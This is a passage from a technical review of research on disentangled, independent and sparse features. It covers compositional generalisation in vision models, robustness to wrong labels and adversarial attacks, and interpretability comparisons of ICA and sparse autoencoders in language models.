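Schott and colleagues therefore tested the encoders. They compared 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D-Real) and computer-generated faces. About 30% of each dataset was for training and the rest for testing, divided in four ways:

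- Random: the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.
- Composition: some combinations are missing from training, although every single value is present. A network might train on small hearts and large squares, then face large hearts.
- Interpolation: values at regular intervals within the range are missing.
- Extrapolation: all values above a threshold are missing.

Four of the approaches were disentanglement methods: the β-VAE, Ada-GVAE and two others that use pairs of observations or an auxiliary variable. For these, the researchers trained the encoder without labels, froze it and trained a small neural network, the readout, to predict the factors from the code. For most of the other approaches, they trained a whole network directly on the labels. For the rest, they fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, which were the only images any approach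 used from outside the training split.

The score is R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the factor), so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Every approach scored much lower on the three systematic splits than on the random one, and the drop was largest on the real photographs. The main exception was Shapes3D, where the approaches largely succeeded at composition and interpolation. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, wall and object stay in nearly the same place in every image, so a network can read most of the colours from fixed pixels.

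When only one factor had a new value, the networks still predicted the others fairly accurately, but their predictions for that factor were too close to its average in the training data. For example, if the training objects have an average size of 0.3 and a test object has a size of 0.9, a typical network might predict 0.5. Networks with quite different designs tended to make similar mistakes.

Three further results concern disentanglement, and at first they seem hard to combine:

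- Among the disentanglement models, the DCI score correlated with the R² of the readout (Pearson correlation 0.63). The strength varied with the dataset and the split, and for composition on Shapes3D it was not statistically significant.
- As a group, the disentanglement models did worse on the systematic splits than the networks trained directly on labels.
- When the readout received the true factors in place of a learned code, it generalised almost perfectly. R² was at least 0.99 on every split, including extrapolation, and also when the signs of the factors were reversed.

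### How all three results can be true

The researchers call the perfect code the oracle. Supplying it removes the hardest part of the problem, which is turning a picture of an unusually large heart into the number for its size. The readout only has to copy that number or flip its sign. Either function is a straight line, which a neural network can continue beyond its training range. A learned encoder, however, has to produce the right number from pixels unlike any it has trained on. The oracle result shows that a perfect code for new images would be enough, but it gives no reason to think that a code that is perfect on the training images will stay perfect on new ones.

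The identifiability theorems also give no reason to expect better generalisation. Schott and colleagues note that these theorems guarantee recovery of the factors only on the training distribution. If the training images contain hearts only up to a certain size, two encoders can give the same outputs for all of those hearts and different outputs for all larger ones, and both will satisfy the guarantee.

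The correlation of 0.63 fits this account, because Schott and colleagues calculated the DCI score on codes for the training and test images together. An encoder that confuses the factors in new images will therefore have a lower disentanglement score as well as a lower R². Since the correlation partly reflects how well each encoder handles new images, it does not isolate the benefit of a code that was already disentangled. The disentanglement models could also all do worse than another group of models, even with this correlation among them.

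The results of Dittadi and colleagues support the same explanation. In the first three tests, their encoders had been trained on the colours, so the codes were reliable and only the predictor had to generalise. Disentanglement then made a clear difference, at least for tree-based predictors. Most of that difference disappeared when the encoder had not been trained on the new kind of image.

Labels shaped every layer of the supervised networks but only the readout of the disentanglement models. The comparison between them shows that disentanglement does not make up for this disadvantage, but it does not test how well a supervised network with disentangled features would generalise, which would be closer to the original proposal.

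### Combining concepts in large vision models

Large models raise the question of whether more training data would solve the problem without any special objective. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of data from its diversity. They considered two concepts at a time, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In training, each value appears in k combinations, and the test uses the combinations that are left. With n = 3 and k = 2, for instance, the training set could be:

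| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | new |
| Blue | new | seen | seen |
| Green | seen | new | seen |

Uselis and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet from random weights on five datasets with n = 3 and k = 2. The network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen, but on new ones its accuracy for at least one of the two concepts usually fell sharply, by about 78% for handwritten digits in unfamiliar colours. Accuracy fell even though they used the test set itself to choose which stage of training to evaluate, which favours the network.

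More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With n = 3 and k = 1, increasing the training set fourfold still left drops of 60% to 80%. This is limited evidence about scale, because when k = 1 every colour appears with exactly one shape, so a network can predict both labels correctly from colour alone. It cannot learn from more such images which feature belongs to which label.

Training on more combinations helped, both when the researchers raised k and when they raised n with k = n − 1. Either change also makes the concepts less dependent in the training data. If all the training combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the two concepts is ln(n/k), which is 1.10 nats for n = 3 and k = 1, 0.41 for n = 3 and k = 2, and 0.11 for n = 10 and k = 9. Independence between the concepts in the data, not between the network's features, appears to help in these experiments.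 However, the experiments cannot separate its effect from that of covering more of the grid.

When the network was trained on fewer than about 10% of the combinations, a linear classifier could not reliably identify the concepts from the network's features, even when given examples of every combination. At moderate coverage, the classifier could identify them, but the network still made many errors on new combinations. Above about 75%, the features became close to additive, and the network's accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets.

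Additive, or linearly factored, means that the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

u(red triangle) = u(red) + u(triangle).

This structure allows a network to work out new combinations from old ones. In the grid above, the red triangle is new, but

u(red triangle) = u(red circle) − u(blue circle) + u(blue triangle),

and the training set contains all three combinations on the right. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with perfectly additive features, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to recognise all the others. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that would be 200 combinations out of 10,000.

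The argument works only if the combinations link all the values together. If red and blue appeared only on squares and circles, and green and yellow only on triangles and stars, every value would still have two combinations, but no sum of observed vectors would give the red triangle. The proof also assumes that the vectors for the values span 2n − 1 dimensions. For 1,000 values per concept, this requires a layer with at least 1,999 units, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails as n grows.

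Features can be additive without having one factor per coordinate, as disentangled features do, because the sum above still holds if we rotate the whole activation space. In the well-trained networks, the directions for the two concepts were nearly perpendicular, but nothing required them to align with individual units. This kind of generalisation seems to depend on each factor making the same contribution whatever the values of the others, and it seems to matter little which units carry that contribution.

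Uselis and colleagues also examined four pre-trained networks, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. They estimated a vector for every value from only two combinations, then used the vectors to classify the rest. Perfectly additive features would give 100% accuracy. On each dataset, the best network exceeded 90% for some concepts but not all. CLIP was better at colours and DINOv2 at shapes. When they instead trained small neural networks on the frozen features, every pre-trained network did better on new combinations than the ResNet trained from scratch. All the pre-trained networks still improved when the classifier saw more combinations.

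The classifier had not been trained on these combinations, but CLIP's training images may well have included coloured digits and red triangles. Its advantage therefore does not prove that its encoder can handle combinations absent from its training data. In Dittadi and colleagues' terms, broad pre-training may turn the difficult case, where the images are unfamiliar to the encoder, into the easier one, where they are unfamiliar only to the predictor. Schott and colleagues' results also support this, since networks pre-trained on ImageNet did better on average on the real photographs than the same designs without pre-training.

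Even large pre-training datasets lack many combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never occur. Even plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or absent. Their results suggest that, for a fixed amount of data, collecting missing combinations is more useful than collecting more examples of common ones. They did not train any of their networks with a disentanglement objective, so it is unknown whether one would reduce the number of combinations a network needs.

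## Whether independent or sparse features improve robustness

A network can also fail on familiar scenes if something has damaged the data. Some training labels may be wrong. Fog, blur or sensor noise may corrupt an image, or an attacker may add an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to cause an error. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to all of these, but a method that helps with one may not help with another.

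An attack can shift a linear unit's output much more than random noise of the same size. If a unit sums 1,024 pixels, each with a weight of +1/32 or −1/32, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every pixel mostly cancels out and typically shifts the output by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the output, which shifts it by 1,024 × 0.01/32 = 0.32. This is 32 times the typical shift from noise, so a network that withstands heavy noise may still fail under a faint attack.

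### Wrong labels

Monosemantic features seem to help a classifier that learns from wrong labels. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a ResNet trained on unlabelled images with SimCLR, the contrastive method mentioned earlier. The ResNet's units are largely polysemantic. To get more monosemantic features, they either passed the network's outputs through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or used non-negative contrastive learning (NCL), which trains the network with the same loss but does not allow negative outputs. With NCL, most outputs are zero, and each unit responds almost only to images of one class.

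They froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier on it, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | SAE features | NCL features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
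| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 35.7% with ordinary features, 39.1% with SAE features and 44.9% with NCL features. Learning is still possible with this many wrong labels because the errors are spread over 99 classes. Among the images of one class, the correct label appears 10% of the time and each wrong label only about 0.9%.

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to label noise rather than to adversarial attack. They also trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on images with added random noise. Both kinds of monosemantic features gave higher accuracy than ordinary ones, and the advantage grew with the noise. In another experiment, they fine-tuned whole networks while keeping the features non-negative. With only 10% of the training images, this lowered accuracy on those images but raised it on new ones by 3.9 percentage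 points. Non-negative features therefore seem to act as a regulariser.

A similar constraint had mixed results in a language model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its developers had trained to avoid harmful answers, and used an automatic judge to score how harmful its answers were afterwards. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the average score was 7.90 with the usual method and 3.53 with non-negative, sparser updates (lower is better). After fine-tuning on general instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 6.12 and 6.04.

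It is less clear why the image features help. Zhang and colleagues found that correctly classified images tended to activate more monosemantic units. But they measured a unit's monosemanticity as the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class among those images. A unit with a high score is already close to a detector for one class, so it is not surprising that a classifier can use it with few correct labels.

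They also prove a result for a single unit and two features, x₁ and x₂, where the label depends on which feature is larger. The monosemantic unit outputs x₁ and the polysemantic one outputs x₁ − x₂. For each unit, they divide the difference between the class means by the product of the two classes' standard deviations. By this measure, the polysemantic unit separates the classes better when the labels are correct, but no better than the monosemantic one when at least 25% of them are wrong.

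The measure may not reflect accuracy. Doubling a unit's output halves the measure, but a linear classifier can compensate by halving the unit's weight. A threshold at zero on x₁ − x₂ classifies every case correctly except for ties, and random errors in fewer than half of the labels do not move the best threshold. With enough examples, the polysemantic unit would therefore still be more accurate. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, but they concern sparse, class-specific features, and neither the SAE nor NCL requires features to be independent.

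### How competition between units could help

Sparse coding offers a more specific reason to expect resistance to changes in the input. It represents an image x as a weighted sum of patterns, the columns of a matrix Φ, and chooses the activations a that minimise

½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|.

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) is a network that finds this minimum by letting its units inhibit each other. In the non-negative version, the internal state of unit k settles at

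uₖ = Φₖᵀx − Σₙ≠ₖ (ΦₖᵀΦₙ) aₙ,

and its activation is uₖ − λ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The more two units' patterns overlap, the more strongly they inhibit each other.

Suppose there are two pixels, two units with the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 0.1. The table compares the competing units with an ordinary rectified layer that has the same weights and threshold but no competition.

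| Input | Ordinary layer | Competing units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.90, 0) |
| (1, 0.04) | (0.90, 0.53) | (0.90, 0) |
| (1, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.66) | (0.79, 0.19) |

Competition between units removes small input changes in some directions and can amplify larger ones. The first unit accounts for enough of the input (1, 0) to keep the second unit inactive. Changing the second pixel by 0.04 therefore leaves the competing code unchanged, while the ordinary layer passes the change on. A change along the first unit's pattern still changes the competing code. Once the second pixel exceeds 0.05, the second unit switches on, and its activation then rises by 1.25 for each unit of change, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary layer.

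*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (Paiton, Frye and colleagues, 2020) gives a geometric explanation of why sparse coding should improve robustness. In an ordinary layer, changing the image in a direction perpendicular to a unit's weights doesn't affect that unit, so an attacker can activate it with an image that otherwise looks unlike its pattern. In a sparse coding network, units compete, and each usually responds less as the image moves away from its pattern. To activate a unit strongly, the attacker has to make the image resemble that pattern, which should take a larger and more visible change.

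To test this, they trained an LCA layer without labels, then a classifier on its activations. The control was an ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and equally well-calibrated confidence. The attack followed the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that most quickly made a randomly chosen wrong label more likely. The total change to the image had no limit, and the attack stopped when the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong label.

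In all but one comparison, the attack needed a larger average change to fool the network with the LCA layer than to fool the control, measured over 10,000 test images from MNIST or a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 and with deeper classifiers. On MNIST, the altered digits also looked more like the attack's target digits. However, the control's first layer was trained with labels and the LCA layer was not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of competition from that of unsupervised learning.

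Paiton and colleagues also compared LCA with reconstruction ICA, the method that Le and colleagues adapted for video frames, on patches of natural images. Both learned edge filters, but LCA's units, which compete with one another, responded to a narrower range of orientations. A linear network with the same weights as the LCA network responded strongly to many more patches than the LCA network did, so the extra selectivity came from competition rather than the filters. If competition also protects against attacks, an ICA layer with similar filters but no competition would lack that protection, but Paiton and colleagues did not test this by attacking an ICA network.

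### Attacks that take the sparse layer into account

How robust a defence appears depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, while a white-box attacker knows all the weights and can calculate how each pixel affects those outputs.

*LCANets* (2022) describes convolutional networks with a sparse-coding layer at the front. They were about as accurate as standard networks on clean images and videos, and significantly more accurate on corrupted images. Teti's slides on *LCANets* show that the networks were also competitive under a black-box attack on a video classifier. But a white-box attack defeated them, and a ResNet adversarially trained on attacked examples did better. The paper concludes that sparse-coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

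Teti attributes the earlier optimism partly to attacks that used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. Researchers testing several earlier defences computed the attack on a standard network, then used sparse coding to clean the images before classifying them. This criticism does not seem to apply to Paiton and colleagues, who describe a gradient attack on the network that contained the sparse layer. However, their attack and networks differed from Teti's. Even if an attack must change small greyscale images more to fool a network, that network may not resist a strong attack within a fixed limit.

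Some defences look strong only because they obscure the gradient that the attack follows. In the two-pixel example, changing the second pixel by less than 0.05 has no effect on the second unit, so the gradient does not show that a slightly larger change would activate it. A gradient attack may stop there even though another attack would succeed. Randomness can also hide the gradient, but an attacker can average it over several runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences relied on obscured gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

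Other front ends use fixed filters instead of learned sparse codes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that begin with edge filters modelled on the visual cortex, followed by non-linear functions and random noise. These networks beat the corresponding ordinary networks by 18% and the best earlier methods by 3%, averaged over white-box attacks and common corruptions. The edge filters resemble those of ICA, but every component contributed, including the noise, so the filters alone do not explain the gain.

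Sparse-coding layers can still help when added to other defences. In *LCANets*, networks that combined such a layer with adversarial training were significantly more robust to corruption and attack than networks with adversarial training alone. *LCANets++* (2023) uses several sparse-coding layers in an audio classifier and reports fewer errors on perturbed recordings.

### Autoencoders that penalise dependence

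Disentangling autoencoders are a more direct test of independence, because some of them penalise total correlation. To attack a VAE, an attacker looks for a small change to the input that moves its code close to the code of a chosen image, so that the decoder produces that image.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that methods for disentangling the code, including a penalty on total correlation, made adversarial attacks on VAEs harder but worsened reconstruction. They reduced this problem by applying the penalty to a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of codes. These models reconstructed images accurately, resisted the attacks better and made later tasks that used their codes more robust.

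An autoencoder whose code does not depend on its input can have perfectly independent features, and no attack can affect it, but it reconstructs the input poorly. A fair comparison of robustness therefore needs models with similar reconstruction error.

Even then, independence may not be the cause. If the encoder adds more noise to its codes, the decoder has to produce similar images from neighbouring codes, so small changes to the code matter less. Locatello and colleagues found that the usual penalties often reduce the total correlation of the noisy codes but not of their means. The extra robustness might therefore come from the noise. Comparing models with equal noise and reconstruction error but different total correlation would help separate the two explanations.

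### Predictive features that are easy to disturb

A more basic objection comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but that a tiny change can reverse. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Many useful features are not robustly useful, but ordinary training uses them because they improve accuracy.

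"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment in which each training image was perturbed until a network assigned it to a wrong class, then given that wrong label. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong. A new network trained on this set still classified unperturbed images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns typical of the target classes in normal images.

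A feature can be independent of the others and still be easy to change with a small perturbation. Suppose an image contains two independent factors, a bold shape with a standard deviation of 10 and a faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both help to predict the label. ICA keeps both. It may also make the representation more sensitive to the texture, because whitening divides each factor by its standard deviation. Changing the image by 0.1 along the texture then moves the texture coordinate by a full standard deviation, while the same change along the shape moves the shape coordinate by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Discarding low-variance directions before ICA would remove the texture, but that protection would come from PCA rather than from independence.

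Independence can also make a network more sensitive to the failure of its own units. *Information theoretic learning of robust deep representations* (Pinchaud, 2019) gives an example with two independent on-off units, each equally likely to be on or off, where the answer depends on whether they differ. Together the units determine the answer, but if one fails, the other gives no information about it.

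The three units with independent errors in the section on pre-training behave differently. If one starts to produce random outputs, their majority vote is still correct 90% of the time, down from 97.2%. Their outputs are independent given the correct label, but not overall. Pinchaud proposes training units so that every subset of them carries as much information as possible about the label, which favours independence given the label. His practical objective also encourages pairs of units to be independent overall. His experiments are preliminary.

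### Adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses brittle features directly. At every step, the program searches for the perturbation δ within a fixed limit ε that most increases the loss ℓ, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed example:

minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(θ, x + δ), with every pixel change at most ε.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, combined this with an unsupervised stage on CIFAR-10. In one version, the network first learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated, which needs no human labels. They then trained the whole network on the labels and attacked it with up to 20 gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

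| Unsupervised stage | Training on labels | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| None | Adversarial | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 86.7% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 85.7% | 50.4% |

Ordinary unsupervised pre-training gave no protection on its own. When adversarial training followed, it raised accuracy under attack by almost four points and halved the number of passes through the data that this training needed. Ordinary fine-tuning removed all the robustness gained from adversarial unsupervised pre-training. When Chen and colleagues froze the pre-trained layers to prevent this, accuracy under attack was 18.2% with one unsupervised task, and 6.3% and 2.7% with two others. None of these tasks required independent features,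 so the results are evidence against relying on unsupervised pre-training in general, but they do not show whether an independence objective would do better.

Adversarial training may produce features like those of ICA. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, study data generated by rotating independent, sparse factors and adding a little noise. For a class of two-layer networks, they prove that many solutions fit clean data about equally well, including some whose hidden units mix several factors. In the solutions that are also nearly optimal under adversarial attack, all but a vanishing share of the hidden units carry a single factor.

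Mixed units make a network easier to attack because the attacker can exploit factors that are absent from the image. If a hidden unit responds to both stripes and fur, an image with stripes activates it, and the attacker can then change the output by adding a trace of fur. If each unit responds to only one factor, the units for absent factors stay off, so adding a trace of one of those factors doesn't change the output. Suppose 1,000 factors matter equally and 10 are present. In the theory, the effect of a small attack is proportional to √10 (about 3.2) when every unit responds to one factor, but can rise to √1,000 (about 32) when mixed units let the attacker use every factor.

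This is the best theoretical argument for separated features as a defence. The factors in this model are independent, non-Gaussian and linearly mixed, so ICA should also find them without attacks during training, though only approximately because of the added noise. In photographs, however, the mixing is non-linear, so Comon's guarantee does not apply.

Xing and colleagues also prove that if pre-training separates the factors perfectly, ordinary training on a later task is enough for good robustness. The 18.2% that Chen and colleagues measured with frozen layers shows that this result does not carry over easily to real networks. However, they also trained a block of new layers on top, and their pre-trained units may have been far from perfectly separated.

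### Whether superposition causes the vulnerability

Superposition offers a similar explanation. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Any two directions overlap slightly, with a cosine typically about 0.1 in size and random in sign. On an ordinary input with five other features active at strength 1, the interference shifts the reading of a given feature by about 0.2. An attacker who can move each of the other 999 features by only 0.01, always in the direction that increases the interference, shifts the reading by about 0.8. Sparse activity keeps interference small on ordinary inputs but does not protect against many small changes chosen to add up.

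Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. Zhang and colleagues used a similar model with 40 features and 20 dimensions to study random noise. The version with superposition classified clean data better because it kept more features, but the version that kept only 20 features did better when the researchers added noise to the inputs or labels.

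Two papers from 2025 extend the argument to attacks on larger networks. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, report that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and adversarial training changes the amount of superposition. They also found that adversarial training has this effect in an 18-layer ResNet. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that the arrangement of features in synthetic models predicts which perturbations will work. This could explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another with similar training, since the two may arrange their features alike. The paper reports that these findings persist in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

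The toy experiments show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. The ResNet result is weaker evidence about the cause, because adversarial training changes many things at once, and a network that has learned to ignore brittle features may have fewer features to store. A network can also be vulnerable without superposition. The linear unit with 1,024 pixels at the start of this section stores only one feature, and it is vulnerable because many small changes add up in its weighted sum. Removing superposition from a trained network would therefore leave at least this source of vulnerability, along with any brittle features that predict the label.

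## Whether independent directions are easier to interpret

An independent feature isn't always one that people recognise. In the first section's example, the coordinate for "red squares and blue circles" is independent of colour, but few people would think of it as a single concept. Only experiments can show whether independent directions are easier to interpret.

Nearly all relevant experiments run ICA on a network's activations after ordinary training. They test whether the independent directions are easier to interpret than the network's units or other directions. ICA has no influence on what the network learns in these experiments, so they do not test the original proposal.

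### How researchers measure interpretability

In a matching task, people use examples to predict what else a unit responds to. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a version by Zimmermann and colleagues, similar to the one Passi and colleagues used. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. The unit's score is the share of participants who chose correctly.

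Labelling is more demanding because the annotator has to put the pattern into words. They read the inputs that activate a feature most, write a short description, and ideally test the description on new inputs.

Automated explanation scoring uses a language model in place of a human annotator. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts that activated a feature and had it write a description. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token (a word or piece of a word) in other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A feature described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the description failed to predict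 the feature's activations.

Two scores that need less compute require only yes-or-no judgements from the language model. In detection, the model classifies texts by whether they contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and classifies them by whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Sparse probing measures how much information a few features carry about a known concept. The researcher ranks the features by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, keeps the top k, and trains a linear classifier on those alone. For example, if one feature is enough to recognise articles about sport, accuracy will be high at k = 1.

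Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a researcher can remove one concept without disturbing others. The researcher trains a classifier for each of several classes, sets the N features most associated with one class to zero, and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the target classifier's drop minus the average drop of the rest. If removing ten features lowers the sport classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 5 points, the score is 0.15.

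A high score in probing or TPP shows that a few features carry a concept the researcher already had in mind, but not that anyone could describe those features. They might also respond to something unrelated that is absent from the test data.

### Clusters did better than ICA in a vision network

Klindt and colleagues automated the matching task for images. Their program chooses the new image most similar to any of the nine examples, measuring similarity by the images' activations in another trained network. They checked it against people's choices using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The program reached 0.71 at best, in the early layers of a ResNet, so it is only a rough substitute for people.

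They then studied an early layer with 256 units in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For each direction, they calculated an interpretability index, which is the average similarity among the five images that most activate that direction. They compared the single units with directions from PCA, ICA, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and non-negative matrix factorisation.

The k-means directions, which point towards the centres of clusters of activations, had the highest mean index, at −0.0159 in arbitrary units. The best sparse autoencoder scored −0.0188, and ICA also scored lower than k-means. The experiment is fairly good evidence that single units are not the most interpretable directions in this layer, but it does not support using independence to find better ones. Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz's result that k-means can recover ICA directions may not apply here, because it concerns whitened data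 with sparse sources.

The index probably favours clustering somewhat. A cluster is a group of images with similar activations, so the images nearest its centre usually look alike. However, the k-means directions also beat single units in the automated matching task when Klindt and colleagues used images that activated each direction only moderately. This held whether the program compared the images' colours, structure or class labels.

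They also added together the standardised activations of every pair of units and checked whether the sum had a higher interpretability index than either unit alone. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. Correlated pairs tended to gain more, yet some uncorrelated pairs also combined into a very interpretable direction. Two units can therefore be uncorrelated and still share a feature that neither shows clearly.

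Interpretability may be more closely related to disentanglement. Klindt and colleagues analysed recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while the animals viewed 2,100 face images. They compared the responses with the codes of 400 β-VAEs. Clusters of activity tended to score higher on disentanglement than single neurons. Neurons and clusters that closely followed one coordinate of a β-VAE also tended to do better in the automated matching task.

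### Sparse autoencoders beside ICA

For language models, the usual tool is the SAE. The version that Cunningham and colleagues trained turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations c, then rebuilds the vector:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, b is a vector of learned offsets, and each row of M is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

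The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes many or large activations, and α sets the balance between them. Every row of M has length one, because training could otherwise reduce the second term just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

The main practical difference between SAEs and ICA is the number of features they can recover. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features in superposition, as unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and only one is active at a time. When the first is active, its projections onto the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With b = 0, an SAE with these three directions gives c = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds the activation exactly. ICA can return only two directions, so it cannot give each feature its own. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the excess kurtosis is also the same at every angle,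 so ICA based on kurtosis cannot favor one pair of axes over another.

| | ICA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in a layer with d dimensions | At most d | Usually several times d |
| What the objective rewards | Uncorrelated, non-Gaussian projections | Accurate reconstruction from few active features |
| Activations for one input | Positive or negative, rarely exactly zero | Zero for most features, positive for the rest |
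| Assumption about the features | Independent | Sparse |

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with twice as many features as dimensions on small Pythia language models, and used ICA as a baseline. They calculated automated explanation scores for 150 features from each method, and for single units, random directions and PCA. The SAE features were much more interpretable by this measure in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they were about as good as ICA components, and in the final layer they showed little improvement.

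The comparison was not entirely fair to ICA. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about four million activations, fewer than they used for the other methods. They also used a standard FastICA program not adapted to language models. In their intervention test, changing a few SAE features altered which name a model predicted, but they compared SAEs with PCA and not with ICA.

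### Getting ICA to converge on language models

In June 2026, *ICA Lens* challenged the view of ICA as a weak baseline. Liu and Han applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, which all have about two billion parameters or fewer. One motive was the amount of data and computing needed to train SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens for each SAE, and the whole project took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. For ICA, Liu and Han collected one million activations per layer.

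Ordinary FastICA often failed on these activations. Some tokens produce vectors far longer than the rest, which distorts the whitening, and a few directions may keep oscillating after all the others have settled. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divided each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening, which they call row normalisation.
- If some directions had not settled when the time limit was reached, they accepted the layer as long as 95% had, and marked the rest as unstable.
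- If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that they could accept before reducing the number of components.

| Rule for accepting a layer | Raw activations | Normalised activations |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction has settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

The increase from 2 to 10 comes partly from a better fit and partly from a more lenient rule. The lenient rule seems reasonable for exploration, since the other directions can still be useful when a few are unstable.

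Row normalisation places every activation on a sphere, so the coordinates cannot be exactly independent. The same is true of the factors in the theorem on contrastive learning. Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of the fitted directions. It was higher for directions in public SAEs than for random ones, and highest for ICA. This confirms that ICA found non-Gaussian directions, but it does not show that they are independent. The result for SAEs is more surprising, because their objective does not include kurtosis.

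### Labels for 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, leaving out those that had not converged. An expert annotator read the examples that activated each component most, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. Strongly positive and strongly negative values of an ICA component may represent different things, so the annotator labelled only the side with the strongest response.

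| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label. The test sentences make these labels more convincing than a list of top examples would. A component of GPT-2 labelled "After" scored −22.7 on a sentence about a puppy running after a ball and +1.5 when the puppy ran through the ball. One labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about when to leave before dinner.

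A second expert wrote further test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. But this expert had seen the original labels and might have described some components differently without them. Several labels also became narrower. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" turned out to refer only to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference. Liu and Han call all their labels working hypotheses.

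The audit shows that most ICA components in these models are easy to label, but not that they are easier to label than other directions. Testing this would require annotators to label ICA components, SAE features, single units and random directions in the same way, without knowing which were which.

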